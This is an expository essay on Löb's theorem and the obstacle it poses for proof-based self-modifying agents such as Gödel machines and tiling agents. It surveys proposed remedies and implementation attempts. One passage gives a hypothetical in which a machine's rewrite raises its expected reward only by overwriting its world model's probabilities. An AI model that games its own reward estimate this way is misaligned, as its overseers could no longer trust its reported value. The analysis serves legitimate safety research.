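Suppose φ is the statement that a new solver never crashes. If A can prove "if A proves φ, then φ is true", then A can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the theorem as saying that a proof system can't trust its own proofs of a statement unless it can already prove the statement.

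The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose A proves □φ → φ. Let B be A with the negation of φ added as an axiom. Since B proves that φ is false, it also proves that A has no proof of φ. But a contradiction in B would amount to a proof of φ in A, so B proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, B is therefore inconsistent, so A proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that A doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that A is consistent. So a consistent A can't prove □φ → φ for every φ.

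If the successor proves φ from A, the present machine can still check that proof and accept φ. But it can't guarantee in advance that all such proofs will have true conclusions. ZFC, the standard system of set theory, has a similar gap. It proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, but it can't prove the single statement that all these finite sets are consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so proving that statement would prove ZFC's own consistency.

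The theorem applies to more than mathematical proof, because it needs only self-referential sentences and a few rules for □, such as "if an agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that several standard logics of knowledge and belief contain these rules, along with assumptions such as "whatever is known is true". Adding self-referential sentences makes those logics inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

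### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying programs in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their model as a sequence of agents in which each builds the next, but only after proving that this achieves a fixed goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the agents "tiling" because the same design repeats from each agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

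Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains the preference for proofs over tests. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the machine, the machine has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. If the axioms are true, proofs have no separate chance of failing at each step. The axioms may be false, but all the rewrites share that one risk, so it doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

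A commenter on the announcement objected that the work's model was one of a vast number of possible models of self-improving AI, so the work would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with some formal model, even a wrong one. Whether or not that reply holds for AI in general, the objection has little force against applying the result to a Gödel machine, which is by definition a program that acts on proofs about itself.

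### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares study the problem in a simple model. An agent makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a, with expected utility EU(o, a). Its fallback policy supplies a default action for every observation. A suggester, which need not be trustworthy, may propose a different action together with a proof from A that the new action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default.

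Now let the suggested action be a rewrite. It creates a successor with its own fallback policy, suggester and axioms A′, and the successor makes the next observation and chooses the next action. The agent can approve the rewrite if it can prove three conditions from A:

- The value of the rewrite is the average of what the successor will earn over the observations it might make, including the chance that it breaks down and no longer works as an agent.
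- If the successor always took its own default action, this average would be at least as high as the value of the old default.
- The action that the successor actually takes is never worse than its default.

Suppose a robot's old default is worth 0.6. After the rewrite, the robot has a 70% chance of finding a corridor clear, a 20% chance of finding it blocked and a 10% chance of breaking down and earning nothing. The successor's default action earns 0.8 in a clear corridor and 0.5 in a blocked one, so its defaults are worth 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66 on average. If the successor departs from its defaults only for something at least as good, the rewrite is worth at least 0.66. That is more than 0.6, so the robot can approve the rewrite.

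The figures for the corridor are facts about the environment, which A may imply. The claim that the successor never does worse than its default is about its reasoning. It either takes the default, in which case there is nothing to prove, or it takes another action because its suggester has supplied a proof from A′ that this action is at least as good. The argument then has to go from "A′ proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". For that, A has to prove

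for every n: if A′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

where φ(n) says that the action with code number n is at least as good as the default.

A designer who believes the axioms are sound would use the same argument to justify building the first agent, A, but A can't use it to justify a successor with the same axioms. By Löb's theorem, A could prove this step only if it already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. In the example, A would have to prove that driving into the wall is no worse than stopping.

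The agent could avoid the general claim by running the successor's code on every possible observation, checking any proof the suggester produced, and adopting it as its own. But then it would have done all of the successor's thinking in advance, and a better searcher is useful because the present machine can't do all that thinking itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. They call this the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares named this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" in a report that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

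### The button that nobody presses

A builder can't supply the missing trust by extending ZFC with an axiom that everything the extended system proves is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, the extended system would be inconsistent, so an agent could use it to prove anything. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example that shows the error without formal logic.

An agent wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares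 call this the procrastination paradox.

In the model, pressing is the default action and is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the identical successor earns. The successor's default is also to press, which is worth 1, and the trust axiom implies that the successor does at least as well as its default. So the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

Schmidhuber's main target theorem requires a strict gain, which blocks this version of the paradox but not a slightly different one. Suppose pressing the button at step t earns 2 − 1/t, which is 1 at the first step, 1.5 at the second and 1.99 at the hundredth. The agent can argue at every step that waiting is strictly better, so it never presses the button and earns nothing. With a deadline, an agent that otherwise reasoned correctly would press the button by the last step, because it would then have no successor to rely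 on.

If the agent uses ZFC without the trust axiom, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately. Here the Löbian obstacle produces the right behaviour. Any remedy for the obstacle must therefore allow safe rewrites without letting the agent put off its task forever.

### Two arguments about Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent that remains a Gödel machine by default, so doing nothing counts as a rewrite into an identical copy. The target theorem compares the value of switching with the value of carrying on, and the obstacle can then arise on both sides of that comparison.

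To put a value on switching, the machine has to predict what the successor will do. If the successor accepts proofs from A, the machine can't prove that those proofs are reliable, so it can't show that the successor will do at least as well as its default. The machine also has to predict what the present searcher will do, so that it can put a value on continuing as it is. As before, without a limit on the possible reward, it can't rule out a lucky result from inconsistent axioms.

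Trusting A would help the machine much more with the value of switching than with the value of continuing to search. It would let the machine show that the successor does at least as well as some known default, which gives a lower bound on the value of switching. But the machine also needs an upper bound on the value of continuing. Even if it could assume that all its future proofs were sound, it would still have to show that none of them would lead to something better than the rewrite it is considering.

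Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by saying that the first proof already covers them. This correctly describes what the machine has to prove, but it doesn't show that A can prove it. The successor will make later rewrites because it finds proofs from A, so the first proof has to establish what acting on those proofs will lead to. The direct way to do this needs the step that Löb's theorem blocks. So a machine might never prove a target theorem even in a fairly ordinary environment that leaves room for improvement, and not only in the "pathological examples" that Schmidhuber acknowledges.

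Steunebrink, who was then working on an implementation, listed the implications of Löb's theorem among the remaining "possible theoretical hurdles" in an October 2013 interview, MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He also warned that a machine that rewrites itself in place may be unable to undo the change, and that a machine that builds a separate successor may be unable to stop a flawed one.

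The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it describes only what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem. If A is sound, any rewrite the machine makes is still better than waiting. But there may be few such rewrites, and the obstacle favours those that end self-improvement. The rewrite in the earlier example earns 0.2 per cycle for 99,000 cycles. If it deletes the searcher, the machine can prove that it will earn 19,800. A version that keeps the searcher will probably earn more, but the machine may be unable to prove that it will earn even 19,800, because the searcher could later act on a bad proof.

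### Speed-ups and restricted successors

The machine needs the same trust in its future proofs even if it can prove that a rewrite will make it do everything it would have done anyway, only sooner. Suppose the present searcher would find its next target theorem after 40,000 cycles, and a rewrite that doubles its speed would cut this to 20,000. If the theorem leads to an increase in reward from 0.1 to 0.2 per cycle, finding it 20,000 cycles earlier gains 2,000 units of reward. But if A is unsound and the theorem leads to a rewrite that ends all reward, finding it 20,000 cycles earlier loses 2,000 units. To justify the faster searcher, the machine has to rule out the second case or show that it is unlikely enough.

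A rewrite that uses fewer computing resources without changing the timing of anything looks more promising. If both versions of the machine would make the same later rewrites at the same moments, the reduction is a gain whether or not those rewrites are good. But the searcher proves theorems about the machine's own code, which the rewrite has changed. A proof about the old program isn't automatically a proof about the new one, so the two versions might find different target theorems at different times. To escape the obstacle completely, the machine would have to prove that both versions find corresponding theorems. Deleting the searcher in the same rewrite would also remove the problem, but the machine could then no longer improve itself.

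Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that the problem becomes much easier if the successor may only think and not act, and suggests that for a self-modifying machine this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A Gödel machine might be free to replace its searcher, for instance, but not the check() instruction that approves rewrites. The machine wouldn't have to trust the new searcher, since check() would reject any invalid proof. However, check() would still approve anything proved in A, so the machine would still have to reason about where proofs in A might lead.

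People outside the machine are in a better position to trust its proofs, because Löb's theorem limits what A can prove about itself, not what other people may reasonably believe about A. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every modification of a self-modifying program should carry a proof, so that one can prove properties of the whole system. An engineer who believes that the proof system is sound can then rely on those proofs.

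### Trusting only short proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a machine with a limited life can only use proofs up to a certain length. Let □ₙφ mean "A has a proof of φ at most n bits long". For any particular n, A can always prove □ₙφ → φ. If there is such a proof, A proves φ. If there isn't, A can prove this by checking every string of up to n bits.

Checking every string would take far too long, but Pudlák's short consistency proofs from the previous section provide a faster way. Applying his method to A together with the negation of φ gives a proof in A that if φ is false, A has no proof of φ up to about n bits long, which is equivalent to □ₙφ → φ. The same method can handle a family of similar statements at once, such as target theorems that differ only in their time t₁.

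A builder could use this by making check() reject any proof longer than, say, 10^12 bits and requiring the same of successors. If we again take Pudlák's range for theories with finitely many axioms and ignore the constants, the proof that A is reliable up to this length would have between about 6 × 10^8 and 10^12 symbols. A machine that writes a billion symbols a second would need between 0.6 seconds and 17 minutes to write it. The constants could make the real time much longer, but for a machine with a life of 100 years, the proof's length is not an absolute barrier.

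The proof that approves a successor also has to be short enough for check() to accept, and Pudlák's range doesn't tell us whether it would be. Suppose it were always ten times as long as the longest proof the successor could accept. A machine with a limit of 10^12 bits could then trust only a successor with a limit of 10^11, which could trust only one with a limit of 10^10. The machine could make at most about a dozen such rewrites before the limit became too small to be useful.

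### Chains of theories

Fallenstein and Soares describe a remedy from a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. It sets no limit on the length of proofs, but the agent's axioms become weaker with each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. None of these theories asserts its own soundness, and all of them are consistent if we assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of large infinite set. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

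Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, although a builder could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead and allow a million rewrites. Since every rewrite takes at least one step, a machine with a limited life could start high enough never to run out. But each successor would still have weaker axioms than its predecessor, which is odd in a machine meant to improve itself. The chain also doesn't help the machine evaluate carrying on unchanged, because its present searcher uses T₇, and T₇ can't prove its own soundness.

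In 2013, Fallenstein removed the countdown for a restricted class of statements. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable for these statements, so an agent can move from T₁ to T₂ to T₃ indefinitely. The statements have the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can decide ψ(ℓ) for each particular ℓ. For example, ψ(ℓ) could be "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", in an environment that a computer could simulate.

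A claim about total expected utility doesn't look like a statement of this kind, because it involves infinitely many future steps. Fallenstein and Soares convert it into one by discounting future rewards. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now counts for 1/2^t of its value. After the first ten steps, all the remaining rewards together are worth at most 1/2^10, or about 0.001. To say that a rewrite is at least as good as the default is then to say that, however many steps of each we calculate,

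rewards from the rewrite so far + the most that could still follow ≥ rewards from the default so far

Each instance of this is a finite calculation, so the whole claim has the right form.

This works for Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite is no worse. A claim of strict improvement has a different form, because it is true only if the calculation shows a gap at some point. A builder could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed margin, such as an improvement of at least 0.001. The procedure still gives only a minimum for what the successor will achieve, so it doesn't resolve the argument about carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a fully satisfying solution remains an open problem.

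### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem depends on proof being all or nothing. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to give its successor's conclusions a high probability without contradicting itself. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but Fallenstein found that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

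Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for handling uncertainty about what a computation will produce. It assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates further. The prices work like probabilities, and their main guarantee is that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from them while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a kind of self-trust. Roughly, the method's present price for a statement, given that its later price will be above 0.9, is also about 0.9 or more. It can therefore defer to conclusions it hasn't reached yet. It could also supply probabilities that a Gödel machine's axioms lack, such as a 5% chance that the searcher will find a certain proof.

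*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses whether a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments could trust itself in a similar way. If the program learned that a good argument for some conclusion existed, it would change its estimate without having to see the argument. The paper presents this as plausible, since Löb's theorem and similar results don't seem to apply, but it doesn't provide such a program.

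Research on tiling has moved in this direction. Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, wrote in *Seeking Collaborators*, a post from late 2024, that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing tiling, and he expected the theorems to need much more development before they could offer practical advice.

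Demski and colleagues published several such theorems the following year. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing any evidence. In one version, the agent chooses its behaviour for every possible observation at once. Any plan that includes a self-modification then has the same effect as behaving in the new way from the start, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, but the agent makes all its decisions in a single computation, so it never has to trust a later one.

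An agent that makes its decisions one at a time does need this trust, and it can have reason to interfere with its other decisions. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, choosing red now has the higher expected payoff, even though choosing green twice would earn the most. It would therefore gain by forcing both choices to be green.

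Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and prove that the agent then has no strict preference for modifying itself. Each self-modification may change only one decision. The agent has to know the rule by which it will make later decisions, but not what it will decide. It also has to know, or overestimate, how good its best later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

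A Gödel machine searches for reasons to change itself, whereas the theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what an agent does and not on how it computes its decisions, so under this assumption a rewrite that only saves computation has no value. The result is therefore more relevant to whether a machine would keep its goal and decision rule than to whether it could justify a faster searcher.

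*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to this work, weakens the assumption about later choices. If the agent misjudges the value of its best later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. The paper uses a learning method related to logical induction to show that, under further conditions, the average error goes to zero. In one version, the agent has to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It doesn't have to try irreversible self-modifications, because it can learn their value by acting as they would have forced it to.

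A guarantee about the long-run average does little to protect a machine that makes one important rewrite early in its single lifetime. The theorem also assumes that the agent uses the same system of prices before and after the modification. If the successor has its own system, as it would if a Gödel machine replaced its searcher and axioms, part of the proof fails. The paper leaves that case open.

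## Attempts to build a Gödel machine and how to judge one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber made the main attempt to build a Gödel machine at IDSIA in the early 2010s. They revised the specification and built a virtual machine for programs that change themselves, but published no proof of a target theorem and no example of a proved rewrite. A few small systems from 2026 rewrite themselves after a computer has checked a proof, but their proofs show only that a change is safe in some limited sense, which is much easier than showing that it is useful.

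### Three faults in the original specification

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, describe three difficulties in implementing the original design. The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, but a program can inspect the instructions it has yet to execute, not future time steps. The target theorem compares two values of switchbit but doesn't specify how that bit leads to switchprog. The design also doesn't define how the machine's state stores the environment, its probability distribution μ, the lifetime T and the rewards.

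They repair all three with continuations, which are explicit representations of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B returns true and D if it returns false". The machine can leave C and D unexpanded until B returns. If it estimates a 70% chance that B returns true, and C is worth 10 units, D is worth 2 and everything else is worth 0, the continuation has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

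Write u₀ and r₀ for the utility and reward functions the machine has now, before any rewrite. In slightly simplified notation, the value of running continuation c from state s is

u₀(s, c) = E_μ(s) [ r₀(s, env) + E[ u₀(s′, c′) ] ]

Here env is a possible environment, weighted by the distribution μ(s) that s contains, and s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The inner expected value averages over the possible results of an instruction. Most instructions have only one result and produce no reward, so the formula usually moves on to the next instruction. It stops when no instructions remain.

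The revised target theorem is

u₀(s, {wait until t; switchprog}) > u₀(s, {scheduler})

In words, if the machine starts from a state s that it expects to be in before time t, then waiting until t and running switchprog has higher expected utility than continuing to run the scheduler, which divides computing time between the solver and the searcher. The right-hand side therefore still includes any rewrites the searcher might find later. Switchprog now appears in the theorem itself, which removes switchbit and the problem that check() had no step for reading it. Switchprog may overwrite the scheduler, so it has to finish by starting a scheduler, old or new. Otherwise the machine would stop, and the lost reward would be counted in any correct proof.

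The formula also omits the lifetime T. A scheduler normally loops forever, so the sum of its rewards may be infinite, and the theorem can't compare two infinite totals. The formula doesn't favour speed by itself either. A program that earns 1 unit for each of 1,000 tasks scores 1,000 whether it takes an hour or a year. To set a deadline, the builder has to include it in the machine's model of what happens next, so that every continuation stops when the machine's life ends.

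### The old goal and the new world model

As in the original design, the machine judges a rewrite by its present goal, so the formula takes u₀ and r₀ from the machine's present state. But it takes μ from the state being evaluated, which may be a later one. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explain that any interesting machine will update its model of the world as it acts, and the formula has to use those updates.

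Taken literally, the rule about using the old reward function protects the goal but not the model. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a generous environment, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a barren one, which gives none. Its expected reward is 0.5 per step. A switchprog that only changes the probability of the generous environment to 1 would double the expected reward without changing the robot's behaviour or surroundings. The rule doesn't block this change, because the reward function stays the same.

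Steunebrink and Schmidhuber don't discuss this case. One remedy would be for the machine to judge changes to its model with the present model, using its present probabilities to predict what it will observe, how it will then update and act, and what those actions will earn. Overwriting the model would then help only if it led to better actions. Schmidhuber's original formula doesn't have this problem, because its μ doesn't depend on what the machine stores.

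### Running both futures in a sandbox

A searcher can use the revised theorem in two ways. It can start from axioms and generate theorems until one has the right form, as in the original design. Or it can start from a candidate rewrite:

1. The searcher writes a switchprog, for instance one that applies a good compiler's optimizations to the machine's code.
2. It chooses a time t far enough ahead to leave room for the evaluation.
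3. It copies the machine's present state.
4. It runs both continuations on the copy until the inequality turns out to be true or false, or until t has passed.
5. If the inequality is true, the machine replaces its present state with the copy, waits until t and runs switchprog. Otherwise the searcher tries another candidate.

The "family" in the paper's title consists of these two methods and mixtures of them.

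Running both futures to the end can amount to a proof if the machine will receive no more input, as in the short-path task.

But there usually isn't time to run them to the end. Suppose 100,000 steps remain and the searcher gets half of them. It splits that half between two futures, so each advances one step for every four the machine takes. Even if the runs skip the waiting period, t has to be at least 80,000 steps away for them to finish in time, so the rewrite can affect only the last 20,000 steps. The runs can stop earlier if the axioms limit what the machine could still earn in the losing future, but that means combining the sandbox with a proof from axioms.

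Step 5 has another problem, because the copy is out of date by the time the evaluation ends. If the solver kept working in the meantime, replacing the present state with the copy erases everything the solver has learned since the copy was made. The comparison doesn't include this loss, because both futures started from the copy. The builder could pause the solver during the evaluation, but that would lose reward. The builder could instead have switchprog carry over the newer data, but then the new software would start from a state that the runs didn't test.

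The sandbox can establish even less in an unknown environment. The copy of a robot's software can't be allowed to move the robot's wheels, so the robot's own model of the world has to supply the response to each command. The runs therefore show only which software does better in that model. For the robot whose axioms ruled out drops in the floor, removing the check for drops would improve the results of every simulated run, because none of the simulated buildings would contain a stairwell.

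The number of futures also grows quickly. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are over a million possible sequences after 20 steps. The searcher could run a few thousand at random, but this would only estimate the difference in utility, and the estimate could be wrong. A machine that rewrote itself based on such an estimate would be testing its rewrites instead of proving that they are better.

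Steunebrink and Schmidhuber use "gödelizing" to mean adding a scheduler and a searcher to an existing program, and they write that this is always harmless. That is true before the first rewrite, when the searcher only uses up a fixed share of the computing time, say 50%, which a computer twice as fast would make up for. After the first rewrite, the program is only as safe as its axioms and utility function, and they warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead to a "poor" program.

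### Sleight

The project's software, Sleight, is designed to let a running program inspect and change itself safely. It consists of a virtual machine and a compiler that translates programs from Scheme, a small and regular programming language, into the virtual machine's code.

A program in a language like Scheme often runs on an interpreter, another program that carries out its instructions. To change the rules it runs by, the program needs access to the interpreter. To change the interpreter's rules, it needs access to whatever runs the interpreter, and so on. Researchers in the 1980s called this a reflective tower, and in theory it has no top or bottom. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, point out that a real tower must have a bottom, because a program can't change its processor's instruction set. They considered running an interpreter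 inside a copy of itself, which works in ordinary Scheme but is slow. Instead, they chose a design with a single interpreter, which they call a reflective bungalow.

The interpreter stores a program's variables and its continuation, the list of steps it is about to take, as linked pairs, just like ordinary data. The program can therefore read and edit them with the functions it uses for any other list. One function, swap-continuation, replaces the current continuation with a different one and returns the old one. A program halfway through a long calculation could use this to replace the remaining steps with a shortcut.

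Sleight imitates the higher levels of the tower by keeping a stack of saved interpreter states. When a program acts at the level of its interpreter, it takes a state off the stack and the single interpreter continues from there. When it starts a new level, it puts the current state on the stack. Steunebrink took this idea from two experimental languages of the 1980s, Brown and Blond.

His own addition was fine control over timing. One step of the interpreter took about 20 nanoseconds on an average computer of 2009, and a program can interrupt a process between any two steps, so it has about 50 million chances a second to do so. By default, the process pauses while it is inspected, which avoids the problem of the four-bit counter that changed while a program was reading it. Sleight also lets a program watch a process that keeps running. A process can easily disable itself, but Steunebrink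 said it can't crash the virtual machine.

Sleight's simplicity should also make proofs easier. The core language in the 2012 chapter has only 21 built-in functions, and the number of memory cells each one uses is known in advance. Axioms describing these functions would be much shorter than axioms for a modern processor. But Sleight is slower than a processor's own language, because even the simplest operation has to go through the interpreter. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wanted an eventual Gödel machine to run directly in the processor's language, which would require the longer axioms.

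### Where the project stopped

The 2011 paper describes an "ongoing effort", and so does the 2012 chapter. The paper's abstract mentions a virtual machine "capable of running the first Gödel Machine implementation", which could be misread to mean that the implementation was finished. Neither the paper nor the chapter reports that the searcher found anything.

In October 2013, Steunebrink told MIRI that the problem of building a system that can inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved". He was working on encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, in a program that runs on Sleight. This corresponds to writing the axioms about the machine's hardware, which the searcher needs first. He didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work on proofs about running code that contains the theorem prover itself and has limited time and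 memory. Löb's theorem was another possible obstacle.

After at least two years, the project had a place to run a Gödel machine and a formula for its target theorem, but no complete set of axioms and no proofs from them. Steunebrink also wasn't optimistic that a researcher could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and sit back. He thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat as they raise children, with regular tests and corrections, and he was working on such a system at the same time.

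The project seems to have gone no further. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) propose machines that learn from experience which of their changes to keep. They doubt that proof-based machines are safe, because such a machine might optimize itself perfectly for a flawed utility function. The 2011 paper gave the same warning, but here it is a reason to choose a different design. Schmidhuber's co-authorship is notable because he designed the Gödel machine.

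Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe another system, Holon, which works out the properties of a structure from the properties of its parts. Schmidhuber also co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which is about coding agents that edit their own code. The agents' designers rely on evaluations instead of proofs. The paper's subtitle describes the method as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

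### Five tests for a claimed implementation

Many programs now modify their own code, and some carry Gödel's name. A program is a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's sense only if it meets five conditions:

1. It has a formal utility function. A list of properties that the new code must keep is not enough, because useless code can have them all.
2. Its axioms describe the code that actually runs, including the searcher and the time each operation takes. If they describe only the source code, a mistake in the compiler can make them false.
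3. It has a proof of a target theorem. A proof that the new code is faster, or gives the same answers, doesn't show that switching now is better than continuing to search.
4. It can rewrite all its software, including the part that checks proofs. The clock, the inputs and the hardware are exceptions in the original design, and a virtual machine can reasonably count as hardware if the axioms describe it.
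5. It has carried out at least one rewrite because of such a proof.

Failing the fourth test may be good engineering, since there are reasons to put a proof checker where the machine can't alter it, but the result would be a different design from the Gödel machine. The IDSIA project had a utility function on paper and an environment in which a program could rewrite all its own code. It lacked what the other three tests require.

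Milawa, an older theorem prover, does better on the last test. It starts with a small proof checker and replaces it with a series of checkers that accept larger proof steps. Before each replacement, Milawa has to prove that anything the new checker accepts can also be proved under the original rules. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the claim is about what has a proof, not about what is true. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives evidence for Milawa's soundness down to the machine code. But Milawa has no utility function, and its designer chose the replacements.

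The recent system closest to a Gödel machine is a reflective tower that Amin built in Lean, a programming language that can check every step of a proof. Each level contains the rule for how the level below applies a function. Under the original rule, (+ 1 2) gives 3 and (2 3 4) gives no result, because 2 isn't a function. A program can request a new rule under which a number in first position means multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. Lean has checked a proof that the new rule agrees with the old one wherever the old one gave a result, so the tower makes the change, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The tower rejects a rule that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

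This is a real rewrite that depends on a real proof. The proof would come close to the relaxed target theorem for a machine whose utility depended only on the results its existing programs return, since none of those change. However, a Gödel machine's utility function normally counts steps, and the new rule takes extra steps to check whether each function is a number. The tower has no way to assess whether the multiplication rule is worth having.

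The tower doesn't search for proofs either. In *lean-emerald*, Amin's compact version of about 3,600 lines, Lean checks the proof beforehand, and the running program only compares a proposed rule with a list of approved ones. At each level, a program can change only two parts of the interpreter, the rule for applying functions and a policy setting.

Another version, *lean-grey*, focuses more on the policy, which determines what changes a level accepts. The level above can replace this policy. Amin proves that the tower's changes preserve earlier results as long as every available policy is sound and shows that this condition is necessary. Under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. Amin expects that no program in the tower can verify the soundness condition for itself, as the incompleteness theorems suggest, but hasn't yet proved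 this.

*climber*, another of Amin's projects, changes its axioms. A language model proposes a new axiom and a Lean proof that it is true, and the system adds the axiom if Lean accepts the proof. The starting system is a weak propositional logic with a symbol for "this system proves". One extension adds the statement that whatever the starting system proves is true, which lets the extended system prove the starting system consistent.

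Lean, a far stronger system than the starting logic, justifies the new axiom here instead of the old axioms. The project therefore doesn't show how a Gödel machine could get past the obstacle that stopped it from adopting stronger axioms. The starting logic can't prove its own consistency because it has no axioms about its symbol for provability, which is a simpler reason than Gödel's. The documentation describes the project as a skeleton with one rung.

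lispmeister (2026), in *Loom in Lean*, proposed something more ambitious, an AI agent that could change itself only in ways that pass Lean's type checker. The first component was to be the agent's memory, with rules such as that every fact about the world must have an expiry limit. The proposal itself gives the best example of why the first test matters. A memory search that always returns nothing would satisfy every rule. To catch it, the builder would have to measure whether the agent's memory was useful, and the proof would not help with that. The next day, lispmeister abandoned the Lean memory because an existing product already did the job.

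| System | Formal utility function | Axioms about its own code | Proved target theorem | All software rewritable | Rewrite after a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA project | On paper | Unfinished | No | Yes, above the virtual machine | No |
| Milawa | No | For its proof checkers | No | Proof checker only | Yes |
| Reflective tower | No | Yes, but in Lean | No | Two parts of each level | Yes |
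| Growing axiom system | No | For its logic, in Lean | No | Axioms only | Yes |
| Loom | No | No | No | No | No |

The statistical system of Wu and colleagues would do better than most of these in the first column because it judges changes by a specified objective, but it fails the third test by design.

A toy machine could probably pass all five tests. It might have a few dozen instructions, a known environment and a searcher that tries a handful of proof techniques. Its one rewrite could be to delete its searcher with 1,500 cycles left, as in the earlier example. It would be a Gödel machine, though one with no practical use. Anyone judging such a demonstration should look at how much the builder put into the axioms. If an axiom states what a solver running alone earns, as in that example, the builder has done most of the reasoning that the machine would otherwise have to do by deriving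 the figure from the solver's code.

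## Whether the required proofs are within reach in 2026

AI systems can now prove famous conjectures and verify a small operating system, with a computer checking every step. A Gödel machine must instead prove that a change to its running program will raise its expected reward in a partly unknown world. Most of that proof is now feasible for some changes to ordinary code. The main difficulty with changes to a learned program is that nobody can write down the facts the proof would start from.

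### "Impossible in practice"

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proofs with tests because they consider it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes are beneficial overall. Their example is a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new tool for running tests, may not help the agent, because its effect depends on the model's training and on the task. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

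Even with an excellent proof searcher, a Gödel machine built around a language model might be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is better. For example, a new tool for an AI agent may be short and provably correct, but its effect on the agent's success depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no known theory lets us predict the agent's behaviour from those numbers without running it. The same problem applies to many of the most valuable changes to current AI systems, including new training data and new instructions. If none of these changes has a provable benefit, the machine might never rewrite itself.

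The paper's introduction qualifies this by saying that such proofs are impossible "without restrictive assumptions about the system". A Gödel machine always has assumptions, its axioms A, and with strong enough axioms some target theorems have proofs only a few lines long. So "impossible" is too strong as a general claim. The important question is whether anyone can write true axioms from which the machine can prove that a useful rewrite is better.

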